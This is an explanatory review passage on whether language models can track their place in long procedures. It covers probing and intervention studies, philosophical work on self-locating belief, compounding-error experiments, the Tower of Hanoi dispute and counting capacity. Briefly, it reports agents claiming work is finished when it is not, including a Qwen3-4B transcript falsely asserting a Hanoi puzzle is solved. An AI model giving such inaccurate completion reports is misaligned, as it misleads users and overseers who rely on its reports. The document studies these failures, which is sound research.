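# Can language models tell where they are in a multi-step task?

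## What it means to know where you are in a task

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies now use these models to carry out procedures with many steps, such as fixing a bug or moving data from one server to another. Some failures are mundane: the model repeats a step, skips one, stops early, or reports that the work is finished when half of it remains. Self-localisation means correctly stating, or acting in line with, one's current place in a task one is carrying out. The term covers several things, and a model can get some of them right and others wrong. Understanding how this happens requires some idea of what a model has to work with.

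### What the model sees and computes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 runs. In each run, the model has only the text so far, with no separate clock or step counter. This text, called the transcript, consists of the instructions, the model's earlier output, and any results from tools. It often includes a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer.

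Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such networks, give the standard description. The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds two updates to it:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

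Here h(ℓ), the hidden state, is a token's vector after layer ℓ. The attention update (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network, then transforms each token's vector separately. Because attention at the newest token can draw on hidden states at earlier ones, a model could in principle carry a count of finished steps forward without writing it down. It could also write the count in the transcript, or keep no count and work one out from the text when a question requires one.

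A language model only emits text, so it needs a harness, the software around it, to act. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompt, runs the tool calls and manages the loop. In a typical round, the model writes a command, such as one to copy a folder to a new server, and the harness executes it, appends the output to the transcript and calls the model again. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness hits a limit. If the transcript grows too long, the harness may shorten it, and the shortened text may omit a step that the agent carried out. The environment state is what the outside system records as done, such as whether the folder is on the new server. Shortening the transcript doesn't change this state, and neither does what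 the model writes about it.

### Reading a position out of hidden states

Researchers who want to know what hidden states contain usually start with a linear probe. They run the model over many texts, save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, label each state with the true value of some quantity (such as the number of steps completed), and train a linear predictor to recover the label. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used such probes to predict, from a single hidden state, how far along a model was in its chain of thought. The paper kept the probes linear because a more powerful predictor might do computation of its own, which would make its success weaker evidence about the model.

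A probe measures whether information is available in a model's hidden state, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses, but does not show whether the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on an ordinary dataset with models trained on a control dataset, where a given linguistic property did not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. So even if a probe can read "three steps done" from a hidden state, the model may not use that information to choose its next action or to answer a question about its progress.

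A poor probe result is also hard to interpret. A linear probe can miss properties that a model encodes nonlinearly, and Barez and colleagues list a number of cases of nonlinear encoding. Yet people often take a poor result to mean that the property is absent, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes.

Changing a hidden state and watching what the model does next gives stronger evidence. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested position this way. A model that reads both images and text had to list every panel in an image that fitted a question, separating the answers with commas. The experimenters took the hidden state at the comma after an answer in one run and copied it into another run, at the colon where the answers begin. If that vector carried information about progress, the model should skip the first answer and go on to the second. It did so with vectors from layers 20 and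 21. The paper calls the information at the comma a cursor, with content like "done up to panel 4". This is a small visual task, and Barez and colleagues warn that one intervention can disturb several features at once, but the experiment links a represented position to behaviour, which a probe alone cannot do.

Other models answer correctly without any such running marker. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which a series of operations changes the contents of several boxes. The contents of the box in question became readable at the end, once the text had named it, but the models did not build up an overall picture of the boxes from token to token. In one of these models, CodeLlama-13B, probes also found no sign of the box's earlier contents building up layer by layer towards the final ones. A model could similarly answer "which step are you on?"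 correctly by working it out from the text when asked, without tracking its step along the way.

### Four meanings of position

"Where are you?" is an ambiguous question in any case. Suppose an agent has to move a company's files to a new server, with this plan:

| Step | Action | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | 10 minutes |
| 2 | Copy them to the new server | 180 minutes |
| 3 | Compare the copies with the originals | 40 minutes |
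| 4 | Point the company's programs at the new server | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Delete the originals | 5 minutes |

The agent stops after step three.

Its step number is four if the number means the next step to do, or three if it means the last one completed. The two conventions are easy to confuse. *ProgressCompass* (2026), which deals with systems that judge how far a robot has got in a task, defines the active step as the number of completed steps plus one. That gives four here, and six once the whole migration is finished.

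The stage is coarser than the step number. It is the phase the task has reached, such as ready to act, partly done or completed. The stopped migration is partly done. An agent that had lost count and believed only two steps were complete would still get the stage right, so a correct stage report is weak evidence that the agent has the right step number.

For the fraction done, *ProgressCompass* uses the formula

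p = ((a − 1) + q) / K

where a is the active step, q is the progress within that step (between 0 and 1) and K is the number of steps. After step three this gives (3 + 0)/5, or 60 per cent. Had the agent stopped halfway through the copying, it would be (1 + 0.5)/5, or 30 per cent. The formula gives every step the same weight, which the paper treats as a convenience for analysis. Measured in minutes, the migration is at 230 out of 240, about 96 per cent. Both figures are correct, and anyone who marks a model's percentage as wrong has to say which one they had in mind.

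The amount remaining is how much of the task is left, such as two steps or ten minutes. An agent can work out its step number by counting finished steps in a record of the past, but the amount remaining depends on what is still to come. The difference hardly matters when the plan is fixed. In a hunt for a software bug, however, nobody knows the total number of steps in advance, so an agent could know exactly how many things it has tried and still have no sound basis for estimating the percentage complete or the finishing time.

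### Describing a process and being in it

Someone could know everything in that table and still not know what to do next. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry described a professor who wants to attend a department meeting on time and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he sits motionless in his office, still believing this, and gets up to go only when he also comes to believe that the meeting starts *now*.

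Perry argues that the professor was not missing some further fact that could be stated without the word "now". Suppose the professor writes "My meeting starts now" on the board and believes for hours that this sentence is true for him at noon. The belief is still true when noon arrives, but nobody has any reason to expect him to move unless he also believes that it is now noon, and stating that belief requires the word "now" again. Perry calls beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook can accept all the same sentences in it and still disagree about which lake they are looking at.

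Perry's own solution separates what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. The professor believes all day that the meeting begins at noon, but he passes from a state he would express as "the meeting will begin" to "it is beginning" and then to "it has begun". The first state fits preparing, the second moving, and the third apologizing. Mellor argues in *Self Time* (1980) that beliefs like "it is beginning" have to change as time passes in order to stay true, so an agent needs what is in effect an internal clock. He adds that no unchanging belief, however accurate, will prompt the agent to act on time.

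Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He starts from the view that to believe a proposition is to place oneself in one of the possible worlds where it holds, then describes people who know which world they are in but are still ignorant of something. One is an insomniac who wonders all night what time it is. He knows that he is awake throughout the night of 13–14 February 1978, and he knows what each part of that night is like. At 3:49 a.m. he lacks no fact about the world, but he does not ascribe to himself, as he is at that moment, the property of being at 3:49. Lewis holds that all belief consists in ascribing a property to oneself, and that beliefs about the world are the special case in which everyone in that world shares the property. He remarks that a map with no dot for its own location does not misrepresent the countryside,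 but one cannot find out from it where one is.

The five-step plan is a map of that sort. A model can have it word for word in the transcript, and can explain why the comparison must come before the deletion, without having established that step four is the current one. That much of Perry and Lewis applies whether or not a model has beliefs. A more modest question is whether a model has an internal representation of its position. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires, among other things, that an internal state carry information about the thing in question and that the model be able to exploit that information. The paper treats probing as a simple test of both. Given the control-dataset result, a probe seems to be much better evidence that the information is present than that the model can exploit it. The cursor in the image task arguably meets both requirements, but meeting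 them would not show that the model believes anything.

A model is better placed than the professor in one respect, because it always computes from the end of the transcript, which gives the text a built-in "now". Lewis discusses an amnesiac, lost in a library, who reads a detailed account of that library. The account can help him work out where he is, but only because he can also see what is around him. For an agent, the latest tool result takes the place of sight. If the last line of the transcript records that the copies match the originals, that line and the plan are enough to establish the agent's position. This fails when the end of the transcript no longer matches the state of the task, perhaps because the harness has removed part of the transcript or a colleague carried out step four during a pause. Perry's example of such a mismatch is Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years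 in the same belief states he fell asleep in.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's objection to the view that action requires self-locating beliefs. In its example, one of two friends sees that his own trousers are on fire. He drops and rolls while the other does not, though both believe the same person is burning and both want that person to roll. Cappelen and Dever attribute the difference to ability, since only one of them can make that body roll. The entry's reply is that agents without self-locating beliefs may be possible even though humans rely on them. Whoever is right about humans, a similar question applies to language models. A model might do step four after step three simply because text of that kind tends to continue that way, without any internal representation that step three is done.

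### Sources of a report, and three abilities

Suppose the stopped agent correctly reports that three of the five steps are done. It could have counted them from the log of its commands in the transcript. It could have used its internal state, where it kept a marker like the cursor as it worked. Or it could have checked an outside record by running a command to inspect the new server.

These sources overlap, because a model computes its hidden states from the transcript and receives the result of an inspection only through the transcript. An outside record can also be incomplete. Step three compares files without changing them, so an agent that looked only at the disks could not tell whether that step had been done. When all the sources agree, a correct report does not show which one the model used. Experiments on introspection try to separate the sources by looking for privileged access,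 meaning knowledge the model has of itself that an observer with the same outside evidence would lack.

The abilities involved are also separable. Keeping one's place means doing the right step next, which a researcher can check by comparing the agent's actions with the environment state. Representing one's place means having a hidden state that encodes the position and affects what the model does. Researchers need probes and interventions to establish this. Reporting one's place means stating it correctly, for example when a test asks which stage the work has reached. An agent that reads a good log can report its place accurately without keeping a running count internally. An agent that has just finished the comparison and goes straight on to step four has kept its place, but it may still tell the user that the migration is complete.

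## Keeping one's place while carrying out a long procedure

An agent that makes its own plan can fail because the plan is bad. To test whether a model can keep its place, researchers therefore remove planning from the task by writing out every step for the model to carry out. The steps are easy, such as adding two numbers, but many models still fail at long procedures, partly because even a small chance of error at each step compounds over many steps.

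### Compounding, slips and lost places

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another. It then completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length H at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s:

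H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at one half, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time lasts 69 steps and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time lasts 693, although the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. It also treats all errors alike. The five-step procedure below, with inputs S1 = 5 and S2 = 8, comes from a prompt in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns show hypothetical mistakes.

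| Step | Instruction | Correct run | Wrong product at step 2 | Step 4 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | S4 = S2 × S3 | 104 | 96 | 104 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 ÷ S2 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 − S2 | 5 | 4 | (none) |
| 5 | S7 = S2 × S6 | 40 | 32 | 104 |

A model can get a long calculation wrong by multiplying incorrectly while still doing every step in order. It can also lose its place, for example by going from step 3 to step 5 and using the result of step 3 where the result of step 4 belongs. If either mistake had a 1 per cent chance of happening at each step, accuracy would fall in the same way as the number of steps grew. Scoring only the final answer therefore doesn't show which mistake the model made.

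### Procedures of 5 to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues generated arithmetic procedures of this kind with 5 to 95 steps, in increments of 10. They varied the size and type of the inputs, the operations, and how far back the values used in a step could come from. This gave 55 synthetic datasets of 1,000 problems each. They ran 15 models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and told each to show every step and then put the result between answer tags. First-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's first tagged answer was right to three decimal places.

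Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent on 5-step procedures to 20 per cent on 95-step ones. Six models lost more than 55 points, including Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model and the largest in the test. Accuracy was also about 24 points lower when a step could draw on any of the last seven values than when it used only the latest.

These averages don't fit a constant error rate per step. At a constant rate, a model that succeeds 63 per cent of the time over 5 steps would get each step right about 91 per cent of the time and complete 95 steps roughly once in 6,500 attempts. The models actually completed 95 steps in one attempt out of five, probably because the average mixes very different cases. Models did about 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where results can pass 10¹⁹⁰ or become very large when a divisor is close to zero. Two of the models did very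 badly at every length. A reliable model may well complete 95 additions, while a weak one fails within five divisions.

Panda and colleagues also examined the outputs to see how the long runs failed. The share containing any readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. A missing answer might mean that the model got stuck in a loop, ran out of room or dropped the required format, and the count doesn't distinguish between these causes.

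Early answers are also ambiguous. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b often answered near the start of its output without writing out the steps. Qwen3-4B also answered early relative to the length of its output, but it typically wrote out all the steps before answering and then continued writing at length. Few models recovered from a wrong first answer. The paper's abstract lists self-correction as one of the behaviors in failed runs, but giving credit for any correct answer, rather than only the first, raised accuracy by just 0.03 points on average.

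The most direct evidence on place-keeping is a count of step labels. A program searched each output for "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and classed a run as under-executed if it had fewer labels than the procedure had steps. The share of runs with exactly the right number of labels fell by 57 percentage points from the shortest procedures to the longest for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and by 54 points for Qwen3-4B. Panda and colleagues conclude that errors in long procedures come more from incomplete execution than from faulty arithmetic.

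Counting step labels does not seem to be enough to tell whether a model has kept its place. A run that repeats step 12 and omits step 40 still has the right number of labels. A model that condenses ten steps into one line produces nine labels too few, even if it hasn't lost its place. For gpt-oss-120b, the share of exact counts changed by less than 3 points while accuracy fell by more than 55, so missing labels explain little of its decline. The study does show that steps go missing from long runs, but finding out which steps, and whether the model then resumed at the wrong point, would require comparing each run with the correct one, step by step.

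### A running total, and errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues isolated execution more completely. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The model doesn't have to plan ahead or recall anything from training, because the words it receives provide the plan and the dictionary provides the knowledge.

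The experimenters give the model one word at a time, so it can hardly skip a step. It can lose the total, but the experimenters track which step it is on.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The researchers also scored each update against the model's own previous total, so that one early mistake would not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the task went on, so the models were getting worse at the individual steps.

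Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to add a supplied number to a running total, and it was worst when they also had to look up the number. Sinha and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to keeping the total up to date.

They considered two explanations for the decline, that the transcript gets longer and that it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate them, they rewrote the history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length alone does some harm. But accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely. They suggest this happens because training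 rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a record full of them.

The injected errors were all wrong numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether skipping one step makes a model more likely to skip others. Sinha and colleagues also looked for signs of self-conditioning in real agent work, using another group's annotated failures from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled it. One category they counted was an agent misjudging its progress because of its own earlier output. These are rough estimates from reading the annotations, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as having no better idea.

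Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, and those with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But even these models became less accurate as errors in the history increased.

Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode helped more, making it equally accurate at turn 100 whether the previous totals were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The mode is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely text, and the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. They also noticed that the model's reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier totals. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy. Telling models to recheck their work didn't either, and it used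 up context and introduced new errors. Deleting older turns helped, but that is possible only in tasks like this one, where the next step needs only the latest total.

Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list they could sum with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't sum four words, while the related reasoning model R1 could sum over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Here a model does have to work its way down the list and could lose its place, but the score depends only on the final sum. The list length also somewhat overstates the number of sequential steps, since a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel.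 Reasoning helped just as much in a version with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel.

### Telling a slip from a skip

A September 2026 experiment can separate the two kinds of failure. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by updating four numbers over 64 rounds. Each round took three tool calls, and the whole procedure took 196, including two at the start and two at the end. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, and the model had to choose the next call and copy the right numbers into it in the right order.

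Pai and Xian compared every call with the correct sequence. A wrong number in the right call is a slip, and a missing or repeated call means that the model has lost its place. They found both kinds of error, and the most common new error in failed runs was a slip in which the model put the four numbers in the wrong order at the end of a round. Other runs dropped or repeated calls, or finished early, in one case after 172 calls.

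Seven long runs jumped straight from round 39 to round 48, which no successful run did. MD5's rounds come in four blocks of 16, and the skipped rounds, 40 to 47, are the second half of the third block. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31, the second half of the second block. Errors that occurred independently at each step would not keep recurring at the same point. Seven runs of one model is a small sample, but this is the clearest case in any of these experiments of a model losing its place, because it stops at one natural boundary and resumes at another, eight rounds too late.

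If each call succeeded 99 per cent of the time, only 14 per cent of runs would succeed. Pai and Xian report that 21 (62 per cent) of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint through their main provider got it right. That leaves out 71 runs that produced none. The researchers aborted some of these during development, but others failed by looping or stopping early, the kinds of failure at issue here. Counting all 105 runs, the success rate is 20 per cent. The true rate is presumably between the two, and finding it would require a fixed set of runs.

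Success depended heavily on whether the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning in the transcript. When it did, the model could get through all 196 calls. When Pai and Xian moved the same text from the reasoning channel to the model's visible messages, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. This is odd because the earlier tool calls include round numbers, which would have been enough for the model to find its place if it could read them. Pai and Xian conclude that the reasoning channel acts as working memory, but an unfamiliar format might also have confused the model. The result contrasts with that of Sinha and colleagues, whose thinking models did well with their old reasoning deleted. However, Sinha and colleagues' task was easier to do without the old reasoning, since a model could recompute the total from the list of words.

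They also replaced the exact tools with a second copy of gpt-oss-120b, which did the arithmetic three times and returned the majority answer. When a full run failed in this setup, it was still usually because the first copy mishandled the four numbers. Correcting every arithmetic result did not make such a run succeed.

The evidence for the newest commercial models is less direct. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tests models on building executable 3D worlds in which events unfold in stages. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and Claude Fable 5.1 did similarly inside Anthropic's coding harness. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. A world with more stages is also harder to design, so these scores don't measure place-keeping alone. They do suggest that the strongest models still have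 trouble with long sequences, and that the harness makes a considerable difference.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about these failures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which N disks of different sizes start on one of three pegs, largest at the bottom. The player moves them all to another peg, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and a short recursive rule generates it.

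In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at 5 disks, but models began to fail at around 8, and with more disks accuracy fell to zero. The researchers then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to execute it. Performance did not improve, and accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks. They took this as evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps, since executing an algorithm should need much less computation than finding one.

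Critics questioned what the test measured. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected to measuring difficulty by solution length, because each Hanoi move is trivial to decide however many there are. It also reported preliminary tests that asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, rather than the moves themselves. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 were highly accurate on this version and used under 5,000 tokens. Another common objection was that the models ran into their output limits, or gave up because they could tell they would reach them.

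The output limit matters for large puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. At a guess of ten tokens per move, listing them would take over 300,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues allowed only 64,000. Twelve disks would take about 41,000 tokens before any reasoning. Eight disks would need only about 2,600, so the limit is unlikely to explain failures there. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested up to 8 disks with a budget of 30,000 tokens and concluded that token limits were not the main constraint. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages, so that no single answer had to be long. According to Panda and colleagues' summary, it found that performance varies substantially with the design and complexity of the task.

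Compounding accounts for much of the apparent cliff. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse when one plots accuracy against the number of disks:

| Disks | Moves | Flawless runs at 99% per move | Flawless runs at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

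A constant risk of error on each move doesn't explain everything, because the size of the puzzle would then make no difference to how far a model gets before its first mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 correct moves with 10. Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, usually with plenty of their token budget left. Giving up on a long answer would fit both observations, at least for the larger puzzles.

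The two sides' main results are compatible, because a model can write a correct program for the puzzle and still fail to carry out the moves. Similarly, an agent can recite a migration plan and lose track of which step is next. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple study already had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before failing. If so, that would explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues were right that the models fail in execution, but this is weak evidence about their ability to solve the problem, as the critics said. Having the model write a program is the better method for anyone who only needs the puzzle solved.

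*LEAD* (2026) studied the execution problem, again with the solution strategy in the prompt. It compared shortening the context with splitting the task into isolated steps, and found that isolation mattered most. This partly fits the running-total experiment, since an isolated step exposes the model to fewer of its earlier mistakes. The model also no longer has to keep its place, because something else has to decide which step comes next.

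None of the accuracy figures in the dispute separate illegal moves caused by misremembering the disks from those caused by being at the wrong point in the sequence. A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) contains a possible example of the second kind. Qwen3-4B, working on 7 disks without reasoning first, made 22 correct moves and then tried to move disk 5 onto a smaller one. In the shortest solution, the move number alone determines which disk to move. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, including the 23rd, and disk 5 moves on turns 16, 48, 80 and 112. The model's move therefore belonged to a different part of the sequence, though one transcript can't show what caused it. The model kept making invalid moves for another 40 turns. At move 63, which would complete a six-disk puzzle but is only about halfway through the 127 moves needed for seven disks, it output a claim that all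 the disks had reached the last peg.

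## Counting identical items, and why an internal count can fail to reach the answer

The round numbers in the MD5 procedure help a model keep track of its position. To test whether a model can do this without such help, experimenters have to remove such markers. Dai and Fan (2026) do so in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* by giving a model a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asking how many times the letter occurs.

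Each item in the string adds one to the total, but no item shows the total so far. Writing down the count partway doesn't help much, because a model that writes "37" can't find the thirty-seventh "a" again. The file migration is easier in this respect, because each step leaves a different line in the log. Dai and Fan therefore propose counting as the minimal case of what they call task modeling, which means keeping a running summary that depends on every step so far and isn't contained in any single part of the text.

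### How far models can count

The experimenters give each model lists of one item, two items, three items and so on, with one attempt at each length. Only the exact number counts as correct. They switch tools off, since a one-line program would solve the problem. They then look for the length that best divides the record into a part where the model is mostly right and a part where it is mostly wrong. For a split after length k in a record of n lengths, with c₁ correct answers before the split and c₂ after it, the log-likelihood is

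ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

where p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k) are the success rates on the two sides. The counting capacity is the k that makes this largest, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ below it. The split must also beat a single success rate for the whole record by more than ln n.

Suppose a model gets 58 of the first 60 lengths right and 3 of the next 40. A split at 60 gives a log-likelihood of about −19, against −67 for a single rate. The improvement of 47 is far above ln 100 (about 4.6), so this model has a capacity of 60. The position of the first mistake would be a worse measure of capacity, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model made a mistake and then answered correctly at some greater length.

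Those 296 measurements cover 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the test could have gone up to 3,000. Every measurement that ended in wrong answers, rather than at the output limit, showed a boundary of this kind. Newer models do slightly better as a group, with a median of 27 for those released in 2024 and 56 for those released in 2026. But some recent models count much less far than their predecessors:

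| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Small differences here mean little, because two scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 per cent.

In models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly, accuracy typically collapsed from above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent within about a tenth of the model's capacity, which is 30 items for a model that can count to 300. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the decline would be much more gradual. By the compounding formula, a model with a 50 per cent chance of counting 300 items correctly would fall below 80 per cent at about 97 items and wouldn't reach 20 per cent until nearly 700. A small fixed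 risk of missing each item therefore doesn't explain the collapse.

Some wrong answers are off by a few items, some are off by a round amount, and others are round numbers that have little to do with the length of the list. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the boundary, and its last digit was usually right. It made the same mistake about half the time when it had to spell the number out in words, so writing digits isn't the cause, though a slip in the model's reasoning might be. The error resembles gpt-oss-120b's jump from round 39 to round 48 of MD5, because both models seem to lose a whole block but keep roughly the right place within it.

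A model with a general-purpose counter should also count equally well whatever the symbols are. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when the letters were separated by commas but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Still, models that counted well in one format mostly counted well in the others. Across 16 models and 11 list formats, the choice of model accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in log capacity and the format for 6 per cent. Among six models with similar capacities, the shares were 39 and 30 per cent, so the result of comparing two such models could easily depend on the punctuation.

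### Why reasoning doesn't help

Reasoning did not reliably increase the number of items models could count, although it made a large difference to the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan could run with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, while the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7. Sixteen of the models ran out of output tokens when reasoning. Raising the limit fourfold moved the median change from zero to one, though ten of the sixteen still had no clear upper bound.

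With a language model's help, the researchers also classified 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In the largest group, 247 traces, the model wrote the list out again, often numbering the items, and counted the copy. Making a copy of the right length requires stopping at the right point, which is the original problem. In 96 traces the copy ran past the end of the real list, and in 125 it stopped at a round number. One model reached 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual string.

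Correct answers could also be unconnected to the written count. One model abandoned its tally at 93, then gave the correct answer, 198. It may have read the total off its hidden states, or it may have been lucky. Some companies also show only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may leave out part of the count.

The same models can handle long sequences when the items differ. Claude Sonnet 5, which has a counting capacity of about 90, followed a chain of about 300 instructions like "this word points to that word". It also kept a running total through 320 updates, the longest sequence in the test. A model can name each link or update in its reasoning and check it against the prompt. Even copying identical items is easier than counting them, presumably because the model can compare its copy with the original as it goes. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 identical items exactly, but on longer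 lists it duplicated material, adding as many as 475 extra items.

### The count in the hidden states

To see what happens to the count inside a model, Dai and Fan studied six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The models answered immediately, without reasoning. Dai and Fan trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at four depths in each network.

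Below the counting boundary, the probes could recover the count from every layer, most accurately from the early ones. The best probe in each model, with its output rounded to a whole number, gave the exact count 69 to 96 per cent of the time. At the last layer, accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower.

The researchers then applied the same probes to lists just past the boundary. Ideally, a probe's reading would rise by one for each added item. At the earliest layer they probed, the reading rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. At the last layer, the reading fell in all six models as the list got longer. No probe read the exact count more than 11 per cent of the time on these lists. The abstract's claim that the count stays readable past the boundary is therefore generous. The early layers seem to keep a rough indication of size, and the models don't have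 a correct total that they merely fail to output.

A readable count could also be a by-product that the model never uses. The experimenters tested this by changing hidden states and observing the answer:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Move the count reading at the last token of the prompt | Almost none in any model |
| At the last token's final layer, substitute the whole hidden state from another prompt | The answer's first token becomes the other prompt's, in every trial |
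| Shift the count at every item, in the middle layers | The answer moves by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift in three models, and hardly at all in the other three |
| Substitute the hidden states of the last 8 to 12 items from a list of another length | The model continues from the other list's count, giving the exact total in 26 of 51 tests across three models |

The probe finds the count at the last token, but changing the value it reads there has no effect on the answer. Replacing the whole state does change the answer, which is unsurprising because by then the state already contains the number the model is about to write. Copying a number from the prompt or looking one up uses the same output channel. Edits to the items themselves are more informative. In at least some models, the running count builds up across the list, and the middle layers use it to prepare an answer. Past the boundary,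 shifting this count has little or no effect.

The three models that didn't respond may produce the answer in a different way, or may read the count at a layer that the researchers didn't edit. Even in the models that did respond, shifting the edited signal by one item moved the answer by about half an item at most, so that signal is probably not the only one that affects their answers.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

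In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of a count that fails to reach the answer. They asked seven open-weight models to count lists of 3 to 15 items, such as everyday nouns or random strings. The models had to answer with a single integer, though one reasoned first.

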